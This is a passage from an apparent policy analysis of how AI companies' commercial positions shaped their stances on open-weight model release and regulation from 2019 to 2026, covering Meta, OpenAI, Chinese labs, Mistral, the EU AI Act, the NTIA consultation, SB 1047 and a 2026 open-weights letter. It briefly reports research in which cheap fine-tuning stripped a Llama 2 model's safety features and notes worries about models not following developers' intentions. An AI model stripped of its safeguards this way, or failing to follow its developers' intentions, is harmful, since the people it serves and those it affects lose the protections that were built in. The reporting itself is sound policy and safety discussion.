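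Zuckerberg also had a safety reason to be more careful. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI took a similar step in July. A company with no plan to sell access might also have become more cautious that summer, so the timing alone cannot show which reason mattered to him.

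Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 through its own apps and a paid interface, without publishing the weights. That decision fits the change in Meta's business better than it fits the lag rule, because Meta was still trying to catch up. Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press that August, in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, that Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

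On 10 August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a personal computer, under a permissive licence. Zuckerberg wrote in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta released with Glimmer, that restricting the open-source ecosystem would be a mistake and that Meta would "resume" publishing some models. He defended distillation, arguing that people may learn from anything they can observe. Limits on distillation would have hurt Meta, which still trailed the leaders. Two months after Glimmer's release, Constantin (2026) covered Meta's next large model in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*.

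Some of Zuckerberg's other positions suited Meta less well. He opposed restricting foreign open models, even though a ban on Kimi and Qwen would remove the main competition for Meta's own open releases. He also proposed giving governments early copies of unfinished models and letting Meta's independent directors approve its safety criteria for releases. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), the board can review whether each release meets those criteria. Zuckerberg still controls Meta through his shares, so the board's independence has limits.

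The essay treated biological weapons as a reason for humility and said that Meta would adjust its strategy if harmful examples emerged. This is weaker than his caution in July 2025. Waiting for examples is also a poor policy for open weights, because a developer cannot withdraw them once the harm appears.

Meta announced Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026 and said that it had reached the level of the leading models, but published no test results. Three days later it released the weights of a less capable model, Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) calls Muse Spark 1.2. So Meta had waited until it had a better model before it published the one it had promised in August. According to Constantin, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company would generally keep its most powerful models closed "because of both safety and capabilities".

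Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) lists Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten among the hosts that sold access to it from the first day. The hosts compete directly with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Lambert predicted in Interconnects that such a release would severely slow the two companies' revenue growth. In Lambert's view, Meta is flooding the market with cheap access to AI.

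Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open lets many developers use the model for free but includes some commercial terms. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) presents the release as a way to use the exemption in the AI Act. This seems doubtful, because the exemption requires a genuinely free licence and a model of this size may well count as a systemic risk. Glimmer is a better candidate for the exemption.

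Five weeks before Wang's statement, Zuckerberg said on a podcast that it was quite dangerous for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. Constantin described this as close to the opposite of Wang's policy. The two positions are more compatible than that, because Zuckerberg's August essay objected to laboratories that keep powerful models for themselves, and a company can offer a model to the public without publishing its weights. Wang's policy conflicts more sharply with Zuckerberg's 2024 essay, which held that publishing the weights made AI safer. Meta has said that Muse Spark Open met the safety thresholds for release. It could make Wang's safety reason much more credible by showing which of those thresholds Muse Wonder failed.

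### OpenAI returns to open weights

OpenAI first held back a model for safety reasons when it had almost nothing to sell. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which wrote passable text, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news and spam. It released the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A commercial motive doesn't explain the delay very well, although OpenAI set up a profit-making company in March 2019 and needed investors.

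In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through a paid API, saying that the income would pay for research, that few people could run such a large model themselves, and that an API let it cut off abusers. The third reason still holds, but the first two are weaker now because OpenAI's income far exceeds what any research group needed in 2020 and hosting companies run larger models for anyone.

OpenAI changed course after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. Within two weeks its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history and needed a different open-source strategy. On 5 August 2025 it published two models called gpt-oss under a permissive licence. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger closed model, so it gave up little profit from selling access. The release of gpt-oss also gave it something to offer customers who insisted on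 running AI on their own machines and might otherwise have chosen a Chinese model.

Altman changed his mind after a commercial threat, not a discovery about safety, but OpenAI kept its safety argument. It postponed the release in July 2025 for more tests, and Altman noted that weights cannot be recalled once they are released. OpenAI's researchers also fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. The company's view of safety fits its market position, because it allows OpenAI to release a weaker model openly and keep a stronger one closed, but OpenAI also offered a test that outsiders could examine.

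### Why Chinese developers publish

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba all publish the weights of strong models, and the lag rule explains part of this. Their models have usually trailed the best American ones, so foreign customers had little reason to pay for closed access to them. Several other conditions also encourage open release.

A developer that sells access to its models needs chips to serve its customers, and American export rules have left Chinese companies short of them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip embargo was a bigger problem for the company than money. If Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights, an American host can run the model on Nvidia machines that Moonshot could not have bought, so the model reaches more users without using Moonshot's computers.

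Many foreign customers do not trust Chinese servers. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 because of doubts about how it handled personal data. Publishing the weights removes this worry but not others, such as political bias or hidden flaws in the model.

The Chinese government also encourages openness. Its 2021 five-year plan was the first to mention open source, and a national AI plan in August 2025 called for a thriving open-source community. A company that depends on official goodwill has reason to go along. However, government support does not fully explain the releases, since other Chinese companies kept their models closed for years under the same policy. Moonshot, for example, kept its early Kimi models closed and published Kimi K2 in July 2025, after DeepSeek's free models had made its paid service less attractive.

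The companies also earn money in different ways. Alibaba has the clearest complement to open models, since it rents out cloud computing. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* cites a count of more than 150,000 altered versions of Qwen models published on Hugging Face by August 2026. Some companies that use them will rent Alibaba's machines. Alibaba has still kept some of its largest models closed, including Qwen3-Max in 2025. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that could pay for its research, and Liang has described openness as more about culture and attracting talent than about business. Z.ai and Moonshot depend more on selling access and on investors.

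If the lag rule holds, these companies should protect more of their income as they catch up, and Moonshot has. The licence for Kimi K2 required very large users only to display the model's name. Moonshot added the separate agreement for large hosts with Kimi K3, which came much closer to the American leaders. Interconnects describes licences that claim a share of revenue as experiments in funding open models. It also notes that fewer developers now publish base models, the versions from before the last stages of training. Withholding these is another restriction, because outsiders can adapt a base model more freely than a finished one.

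It is harder to tell whether the Chinese companies' views on safety have changed, because most have said little about it. DeepSeek's R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, advised companies that run its open models to add their own safety controls. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It later joined Concordia AI in recommending stricter limits for open-weight models, which could restrict its own releases, and it did so before it had caught up.

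According to Constantin, Alibaba's chairman said in Turin in October 2026 that open source was Europe's only route to independence. Alibaba would profit if Europeans built on Qwen. The argument is partly right, because nobody can switch off weights that a European company already holds. But that company would still depend on Alibaba for the next version unless it had a European supplier.

### Mistral and the newcomers

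Mistral, a French company, is the main European candidate. It published its first model in September 2023 under a permissive licence. In February 2024 it launched Mistral Large as a closed model, with Microsoft as a partner, and ranked it second to OpenAI's GPT-4 among models that anyone could buy access to. By December 2025 it had fallen well behind the American leaders, and it published the weights of Mistral Large 3 for anyone to use. In October 2026 Kitson reported that Mistral had released Large 4, a model with a trillion weights meant to challenge the Chinese lead in open models.

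Mistral closed its best model when the company was near the top and opened it after falling behind, as the lag rule predicts. It is also paid to install and adapt models for European companies and governments that want to keep AI under their own control. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that commercial sales would pay for the company's research. Unlike Meta, Mistral did not say that safety had forced it to close Mistral Large.

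Nvidia has invested in Mistral and in newer developers that promise open models. One of these, the American company Reflection AI, started with tools for programmers. In October 2025 it raised $2 billion, with Nvidia as the lead investor, to build leading open-weight models. It plans to publish the weights but keep most of its training data and methods private, and to earn money from large companies and governments that build on its models. A newcomer has no profits from selling model access to lose, so its enthusiasm for openness is weak evidence of what it would do if it caught up.

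Reflection's shareholders might then disagree, since Nvidia would want the models to stay free, while an investor with no chip business would gain more if the company started charging for access.

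## Who took which side from 2023 to 2025

Three policy fights led many AI companies to state their views publicly before the 2026 dispute. The European Union wrote rules for general-purpose models, the US government asked the public whether it should restrict open weights, and California's legislature passed a bill on the most expensive models.

In mid-2023 OpenAI clearly led the market, followed by Google and Anthropic, according to Vipra and Korinek. Meta's Llama and other open-weight models trailed all three. If a company's layer decides its stance, OpenAI and Anthropic should have wanted restrictions on open weights, Microsoft and Google should have been divided, and the rest of the industry should have opposed them.

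OpenAI's stance at first seemed to fit its place in the AI stack. In May 2023 its CEO, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models but exempt smaller open-source projects.

### The European AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. It barely covered general-purpose models. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI, like Microsoft and Google before it, had lobbied European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. Under that approach, the heaviest duties would fall on the companies that used the models.

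By contrast, the European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act would have required anyone who released a foundation model, meaning a large model that others can adapt to many tasks, to assess its risks, document it and enter it in a public register. This applied even to models under an open-source licence, so a start-up that published weights for free would have had much the same duties as OpenAI. More than 150 executives, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed an open letter against the draft. Hugging Face, GitHub and several non-profits asked for lighter duties on open-source developers.

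Mistral wanted the EU's AI Act to regulate products, not models. It sold models, so rules on products would mostly have burdened its customers. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and held shares in it, advocated for its position. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that model developers follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules.

Negotiators reached a compromise on the EU AI Act on 8 December 2023. The same day, Mistral published the weights of its new model Mixtral through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single company controls. Under the final Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers must also write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models, unless the model is free and open.

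A developer can lose the exemption in several ways:

- The model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.
- The developer earns money from the model. Qiu and colleagues note that the Act disqualifies any open-source product that its maker monetises.
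- The licence limits who may use the model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that depend on the number of users, and Llama's required a separate agreement from companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

The exemption therefore helps developers of small, free models most. Mistral stopped fitting that description less than three months after the deal, when it launched the closed Mistral Large with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament complained that its talk of European independence had misled them. Rules on models would have burdened Mistral's closed products as well as its open ones, so its lobbying is weak evidence of how much it valued openness.

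In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers could follow to show they complied with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral all signed it, although Mistral's chief executive had asked that same month for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

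Meta still had to follow the law after its refusal, but it gave up one way of showing that it complied. The refusal is also weak evidence about Meta's stance on open weights, because Kaplan's objections applied to closed models too, and Zuckerberg announced a more cautious approach to open-sourcing less than two weeks later.

### The US consultation of 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) opened a consultation on 21 February 2024, the day Google published its first Gemma models. NTIA asked about risks, benefits and possible policies, which could have included a ban on releasing some models, but it did not propose a rule. The consultation is the clearest of the three tests because companies were answering a question about open weights rather than AI regulation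 in general.

Meta (2024) argued that restricting American releases would let other countries set the standards the world builds on, and compared such restrictions to the old export limits on encryption in web browsers. It also argued that closed models give a false sense of security, because the weights may be stolen or leaked, and then only the developer knows enough to limit the harm. The concern about theft is fair, but a developer whose weights might be stolen is still in a better position than one that has released them to everyone.

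Meta conceded to the government that it had not published Audiobox, a model that generates speech, because people could use it to impersonate others. It also wrote that publishing models might not make business sense "at first, or even at all", since the next generation could cost more than $1 billion to train. Two years later, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed product.

Microsoft (2024) favoured voluntary guidance based on marginal risk, which is the danger that open weights add beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and books. But for models that could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, it wrote that the government could restrict exports or require a licence for the model or the computers running it. A licensing requirement for the computers would apply to Microsoft's own cloud, but small hosts would find it harder to get a licence.

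GitHub, which Microsoft owns, filed its own comment and was less willing to consider restrictions. NTIA's report from the consultation, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), quotes GitHub's view that the evidence did not justify government limits. It also quotes a Microsoft spokesperson, who told Reuters in 2023 that a choice of models would help the company remain the "go-to cloud platform for AI work". Microsoft was then beginning to offer Llama 2 despite its investment in OpenAI.

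OpenAI (2024) wrote that the best American AI industry would include both open weights and paid access, and it did not ask for a ban on open weights. It wanted developers to test for catastrophic risks in any model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, however they planned to release it. Cheaper models would be exempt because an assessment could use up much of a small developer's budget. OpenAI said testers of open-weight models should also try fine-tuning them to be more dangerous, as a malicious user might.

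As an example of the control that a closed model allows, OpenAI also cited its work with Microsoft to find and cut off hackers working for foreign governments who were using its models. The example serves OpenAI's business interests, but no company that publishes weights can cut off users this way.

Anthropic said in an essay that March that most models were safe to publish, but that open release of the most advanced ones might become hard to reconcile with safety. It wanted independent testing to determine which models were too dangerous.

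Many other companies argued for open release. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises comments from twelve companies and investment firms, and none of the summaries contains a request for a ban. The organisation picked the responses it liked, so the list is not a fair sample. Still, it covers several layers of the stack:

- Intel, which makes chips, argued that openness speeds up both innovation and the discovery of harms.
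- IBM wanted the government to protect open innovation. It also told NTIA that outsiders can evaluate a model only to a limited extent without its weights.
- Databricks, which sells data and AI services to businesses, wanted no limit on open weights even for the most advanced models. It proposed placing legal duties on the companies that deploy AI, many of which are its customers. It published the weights of its own model, DBRX, on the day the consultation closed.
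- Hugging Face and Stability AI said that open-weight models help smaller companies compete.
- Uber, which uses AI in its services, supported wide release as a source of competition and innovation.
- Google asked for a careful assessment of benefits and risks, a milder position than the others took.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned NTIA about AI companies that exaggerate the risks of open models to protect themselves from competition. The firm had a financial interest too, having led an investment in Mistral three months earlier. Mozilla also supported openness but was more willing to criticise its own side, telling NTIA that large companies might use openness for their own ends and had often profited from open-source projects without contributing much back.

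The clearest request for restriction came from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group with no model to sell. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) asked the government to stop the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The group estimated that open models were about a year and a half behind closed ones. Stability AI put the gap at eight to ten months, but it measured how long open models took to match GPT-3.5, which was no longer OpenAI's best model. Each estimate suited the organization that made it, since a long gap gives a government time to act and a short one makes restrictions look futile.

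In conclusions published on 30 July 2024, NTIA found too little evidence to say either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be, so it recommended none for the time being. It wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds fixed in advance and act if a model crossed them. NTIA reasoned that a restriction works only if it is imposed before a dangerous ability appears in an open-weight model, so officials should watch the best closed models for early warning. It also admitted that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks.

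In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, and its July AI plan encouraged open-weight models.

### California's SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, came much closer to restricting a release. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths, and be able to shut the model down. The state's attorney general could sue a developer whose model caused such a catastrophe. Cloud companies would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a model of this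 size.

Early drafts of SB 1047 seemed to require developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, which no publisher of weights could do. In June 2024 Wiener limited this duty to copies under the developer's control. But developers were still responsible for copies that other people modified, unless someone spent at least $10 million on fine-tuning and so became the developer of a new model. NTIA cites research in which fine-tuning removed the safety features of a Llama 2 model for less than $200. If someone did this to a future Llama and caused a catastrophe, a court might ask whether Meta had taken reasonable care by publishing it.

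The bill would not have affected any open-weight model already published, because none had reached its thresholds, but Meta's next models might have reached them. Opponents outside the industry also worried about the bill's effect on future releases. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024) treats the bill as a proposal to limit the distribution of open models, and argues that the US military could benefit from many such models to choose from.

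Meta opposed the bill in a June letter, saying it would discourage open-source releases. Google also opposed it. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it, and Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, organised a letter from founders. Hugging Face, Mozilla and EleutherAI sent joint comments criticising the bill's effects on open development.

OpenAI came out against SB 1047 in August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a letter that the federal government should regulate the risks of advanced AI and that a state law could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill. Only five months earlier, OpenAI had asked for developers of expensive models to assess catastrophic risks, and the bill would have made a similar practice compulsory.

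In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. It wanted the state to punish developers after a catastrophe rather than for inadequate precautions beforehand, and it objected to a new regulatory agency. Legislators accepted many of its requests. On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain.

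Five days later Elon Musk wrote that it was a tough call but California should probably pass the bill. His company xAI had published the weights of its Grok-1 model in March. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies also supported the bill, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which opposed it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their cost, although smaller and more specialised ones could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it has no shutdown requirement and does not make developers liable for modified copies of their models.

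### Counting hits and misses

The table compares the simple prediction with what the companies did. It counts one position for each policy fight in which a company took a clear side. For the EU, it counts lobbying over the Act but not positions on the 2025 code, because by then the law had passed and companies were deciding how to comply with it.

| Layer | Company | Predicted stance on restrictions | Actual stance | Hits | Misses |
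|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Intel | Oppose | Argued for open release (US) | 1 | 0 |
| Cloud services and a share in a closed developer | Microsoft | Divided | Voluntary rules, with licences possible for extreme risks (US) | – | – |
| Most layers | Google | Divided | Asked for assessment (US); opposed (California) | – | – |
| Data and AI services | Databricks | Oppose | Opposed (US) | 1 | 0 |
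| Model library | Hugging Face | Oppose | Opposed (EU, US, California) | 3 | 0 |
| Open-weight models | Meta | Oppose | Opposed (EU, US, California) | 3 | 0 |
| Open-weight models | Mistral | Oppose | Opposed (EU) | 1 | 0 |
| Open-weight models | Stability AI | Oppose | Argued for open release (US) | 1 | 0 |
| Open-weight models and consulting | IBM | Oppose | Argued for open release (US) | 1 | 0 |
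| Applications | Uber | Oppose | Argued for open release (US) | 1 | 0 |
| Investment in start-ups | Andreessen Horowitz | Oppose | Opposed (US, California) | 2 | 0 |
| Lagging developer, some open weights | xAI | Oppose | Musk supported the bill (California) | 0 | 1 |
| Closed models | OpenAI | Support | Sought lighter duties (EU); no ban (US); opposed (California) | 0 | 3 |
| Closed models | Anthropic | Support | Wanted testing before some releases (US); cautious support (California) | 2 | 0 |

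Predicting a company's position from its layer in the AI stack was right 16 times out of 20, while assuming that companies always oppose new restrictions would have been right 17 times. The two forecasts differ only for OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's three positions were the opposite of what its layer predicted. The sample is small, and the results depend on judgements such as counting Anthropic's cautious letter as support.

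OpenAI's opposition makes more sense given that the California bill and the European rules covered closed models as well as open-weight ones. OpenAI would have had to pay for its own compliance in return for some protection from open-weight rivals. It did not need much protection in early 2024, because in the pricing example a closed developer with a large enough lead gains nothing from a ban on open models. By August Meta had published a Llama model close to the best closed ones, which made protection worth more to OpenAI. It still opposed SB 1047, apparently because the bill's cost and uncertainty mattered more to it.

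This explanation fits Anthropic poorly, since it sold the same kind of product and would have had the same duties. Anthropic already had a written safety policy, which made the bill easier to comply with, but so did OpenAI and Google. Their layer of the AI stack cannot explain why Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite sides. Their leaders' different beliefs about the danger are a more likely reason. Anthropic may also have hoped that a reputation for caution would attract business customers, but OpenAI could have hoped for the same.

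Commercial interest partly explains Musk's position. The bill would have burdened OpenAI, which he was suing for abandoning its original mission. It would not have covered Grok-1, which was too small, and xAI had just launched Grok-2 without publishing its weights. But xAI was still trying to catch up and was building a huge data centre to train larger models, so the bill would have imposed costs on it too. Musk had been calling for AI regulation since at least 2017, years before he founded xAI, so conviction explains his position better than profit does.

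A company's layer in the AI stack was a better guide to where it wanted legal duties to fall. OpenAI's early lobbying in Europe, Mistral's campaign and Databricks' comment would all have moved duties from companies that make or supply models to companies that use them. OpenAI's 2024 proposal to assess the most expensive models is an exception, since those duties would have fallen on OpenAI. But it already ran such assessments, and by its own account they cost at most a small fraction of what it spent developing a model.

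## The open-weights letter of July 2026 and who signed it

Most of the rules companies fought over before 2026 also applied to closed models, so a company's stance on those rules revealed little about its view of open weights. In July 2026, American officials were considering measures against Chinese open-weight models, and most large AI companies took a side within weeks.

### Kimi K3 and the reports of a ban

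Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that one independent index ranked it third in the world and another ranked it second. Moonshot said K3 still trailed the most powerful closed models. The company planned to publish the weights on 27 July, so the argument over them began before anyone could download them.

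On 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the US government were reviving efforts to keep Chinese models out of American companies. Officials had considered several measures the year before, including the Entity List, a security warning to discourage companies from using the models, and an executive order that would have let American companies host them only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Colleagues who feared that regulation would slow innovation had stopped all of these measures, but some of those colleagues had since left.

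The New York Times later reported that the options in July also included a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. A group of start-ups asked the White House not to restrict the models. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) quoted one founder's prediction that hundreds of companies would "instantly die", though the founder had an obvious interest in saying so.

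Nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as such, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The debate was about Chinese models, most of which were open-weight. The White House defended openness. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes a post in which Michael Kratsios praised ordinary distillation and condemned covert distillation on an industrial scale. The same week, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes found that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the leading models. This weakened the argument that K3 itself was an urgent cybersecurity threat, though it did not settle what a later model might do.

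### What the signatories asked for

Twenty-five companies and organisations published a three-page letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", on Friday 24 July. They mainly asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. More access to computing would also help several signatories directly, since public money for computing buys chips from Nvidia, servers from Dell and cloud services from Microsoft.

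Microsoft and the other signatories argued that a hospital or a farm should not have to pay the price of the best model for every routine task, and that open weights let customers control their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but pointed out that closed models can also fail or be misused in ways outsiders cannot see. They thought that letting many researchers examine a model might be one of the best ways to make it safe.

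The signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas NTIA reasoned in 2024 that a restriction on open weights has to come before the danger.

The passage on distillation surprised the programmer and blogger Simon Willison because the rest of the letter is about open weights. The passage makes more sense given that Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distillation that same week. The signatories and Kratsios agreed that ordinary distillation is legitimate and unlawful extraction is not, but the signatories opposed broad limits on distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) notes that the letter never mentions China or Moonshot.

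The signers rejected a ban on release and implied that they opposed a ban on using foreign models, but they did not mention two of the five kinds of restriction, compulsory testing before release and liability for harm. A company could therefore sign the letter and still support a testing law. Amazon signed, and in September it called for "rigorous testing" and safeguards, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026).

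### From 25 signatures to more than 270

The first list of signatories included chip and server makers, software companies, security companies and investment firms. The five model developers on it (Meta, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Arcee AI and Reflection) all published weights. Tom's Hardware wrote that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model (one of the most advanced models). This is only roughly true, since Microsoft sold OpenAI's models through its cloud and Meta had its own closed model, Muse Spark.

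The list then grew quickly. A Chinese technology news site tracked the early additions in IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026).

| Date | Signatories | New names |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July, at launch | 25 | Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral |
| 25 July | 32 | OpenAI, Cisco, GitHub |
| 26 July | 50 | Google, AMD, Cloudflare |
| 2 August | 235 | Amazon |
| 3 August | More than 270 | Intel, CoreWeave, SpaceX |

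The 25 July count comes from Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the 2 August count from Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and the last from Microsoft. The reports in between named only some signatories, so Intel, CoreWeave and SpaceX may have joined before August.

Willison wrote that Microsoft shepherded the letter. According to the New York Times, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would secure their market position by persuading the White House to restrict their Chinese rivals. The executives worked out a counter-argument in private messages, phone calls and video conferences. If Google helped to organise the response, its two-day delay in signing probably did not reflect doubt.

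On 27 July Nvidia also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that promotes open models as tools for cyber defence. The Decoder reported that the alliance grew from a handful of members to more than 230. After the protests the administration shelved the idea of a ban and turned to making American models more competitive. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explained that the testing framework the administration announced soon afterwards left out open models.

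### Twenty-two large companies

The table compares the predicted positions of 22 large companies with the dates their names first appeared on a published list of signatories. A company is predicted to sign if restrictions on open-weight models would cost it money, and to refuse if they would earn it money. "Divided" means it has substantial interests on both sides.

| Company | Main business in AI | Prediction | First listed |
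|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Sign | 24 July |
| AMD | Chips | Sign | 26 July |
| Intel | Chips | Sign | 3 August |
| Qualcomm | Chips, mostly for phones | Sign | Not listed |
| Broadcom | Custom chips for Google and OpenAI | Divided | Not listed |
| Dell | Servers | Sign | 24 July |
| Cisco | Network equipment | Sign | 25 July |
| CoreWeave | Cloud | Sign | 3 August |
| Oracle | Cloud, with OpenAI as a major customer | Divided | Not listed |
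| Microsoft | Cloud, with a share in OpenAI | Divided | 24 July |
| Amazon | Cloud, with a share in Anthropic | Divided | 2 August |
| Google | Cloud, chips, closed and open models | Divided | 26 July |
| IBM | Open-weight models and consulting | Sign | 24 July |
| Meta | Models for its own apps, open and closed | Sign | 24 July |
| Mistral | Open-weight models | Sign | 24 July |
| Hugging Face | Model library | Sign | 24 July |
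| Palantir | Applications | Sign | 24 July |
| Salesforce | Applications | Sign | Not listed |
| Apple | Devices that run small models | Sign | Not listed |
| SpaceX | Grok models and data centres | Divided | 3 August |
| OpenAI | Closed models | Refuse | 25 July |
| Anthropic | Closed models | Refuse | Not listed |

The launch-day signatures fit the prediction well. Eight of these companies signed, of which seven were predicted to sign and the other, Microsoft, had interests on both sides. Neither of the two closed developers signed that day. However, the organisers could choose whom to approach first and had good reason to begin with companies likely to agree. AMD and CoreWeave had interests as clear as Dell's but appeared on the lists later, so a late signature is not good evidence of reluctance.

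By 3 August the prediction was no longer more accurate than guessing that every company would sign. It was clear for 16 of the 22 companies. Eleven of the 14 predicted to sign did so. Of the two predicted to refuse, Anthropic did not sign but OpenAI did. If a missing name counts as a refusal, both the prediction and the guess were right for 12 of the 16.

Most of the companies missing from the letter can't fairly be counted as having refused to sign it. Apple, Oracle, Salesforce, Qualcomm and Broadcom may not have been invited, may avoid joint letters, or may have been waiting for legal approval. Oracle's dependence on OpenAI's orders and Salesforce's investment in Anthropic might explain why those two didn't sign, but they don't explain why Apple or Qualcomm didn't.

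Two explanations from the first weekend misread why companies had not signed. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown, but OpenAI and Google signed within two days. IT之家 reported on 26 July that Forbes had attributed Amazon's absence to its investment in Anthropic, but Amazon signed within a week while still owning the shares.

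Anthropic's absence is different, because the company explained it.

### What Anthropic proposed instead

On 27 July Anthropic published a response by Dario Amodei. He rejected a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also described two dangers that worried him more than competition from cheap models.

Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government, above all China's, would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression. This danger does not depend on whether a model has open weights. He thought the worst model might be one that a government trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services.

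Amodei also worried about people using powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and about models that do not reliably follow their developers' intentions. He thought open-weight models might be riskier in these respects, but he did not think banning American businesses from using them would help.

He proposed three measures:

- The United States should not sell advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and it should stop smuggling. Amodei argued that stronger models need more computing and that China cannot make enough chips of its own, so it cannot overtake the United States without American ones.
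- The government should deter industrial-scale distillation, because it takes much less computing than training a model from scratch and so partly defeats the chip controls. Amodei thought it could bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American leaders but not past them.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through compulsory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

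Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. The signatories had used the example of cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within days. Amodei used biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even with a government programme as fast as the one for Covid-19. Each argument could be right in its own field, and Amodei wanted models tested before release to decide such questions.

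All three of Anthropic's proposals would help its business, but its opposition to a ban on Chinese models would not. Chip controls and limits on distillation would slow the Chinese developers that compete with Claude on price, and testing would burden open-weight models more than closed ones. Nvidia has the opposite interest in chip controls, which reduce its sales.

Amodei's case for limits on distillation depends on how much distillation helps. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote on 17 July that he did not think distillation could explain K3's performance. His opinion deserves attention because it went against the interests of his employer, which would also gain from such limits. Nathan Lambert also thinks people overstate distillation's effect, according to Uren. If Ball and Lambert are right, limits would slow Moonshot less than Amodei expects.

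### The accusation of regulatory capture

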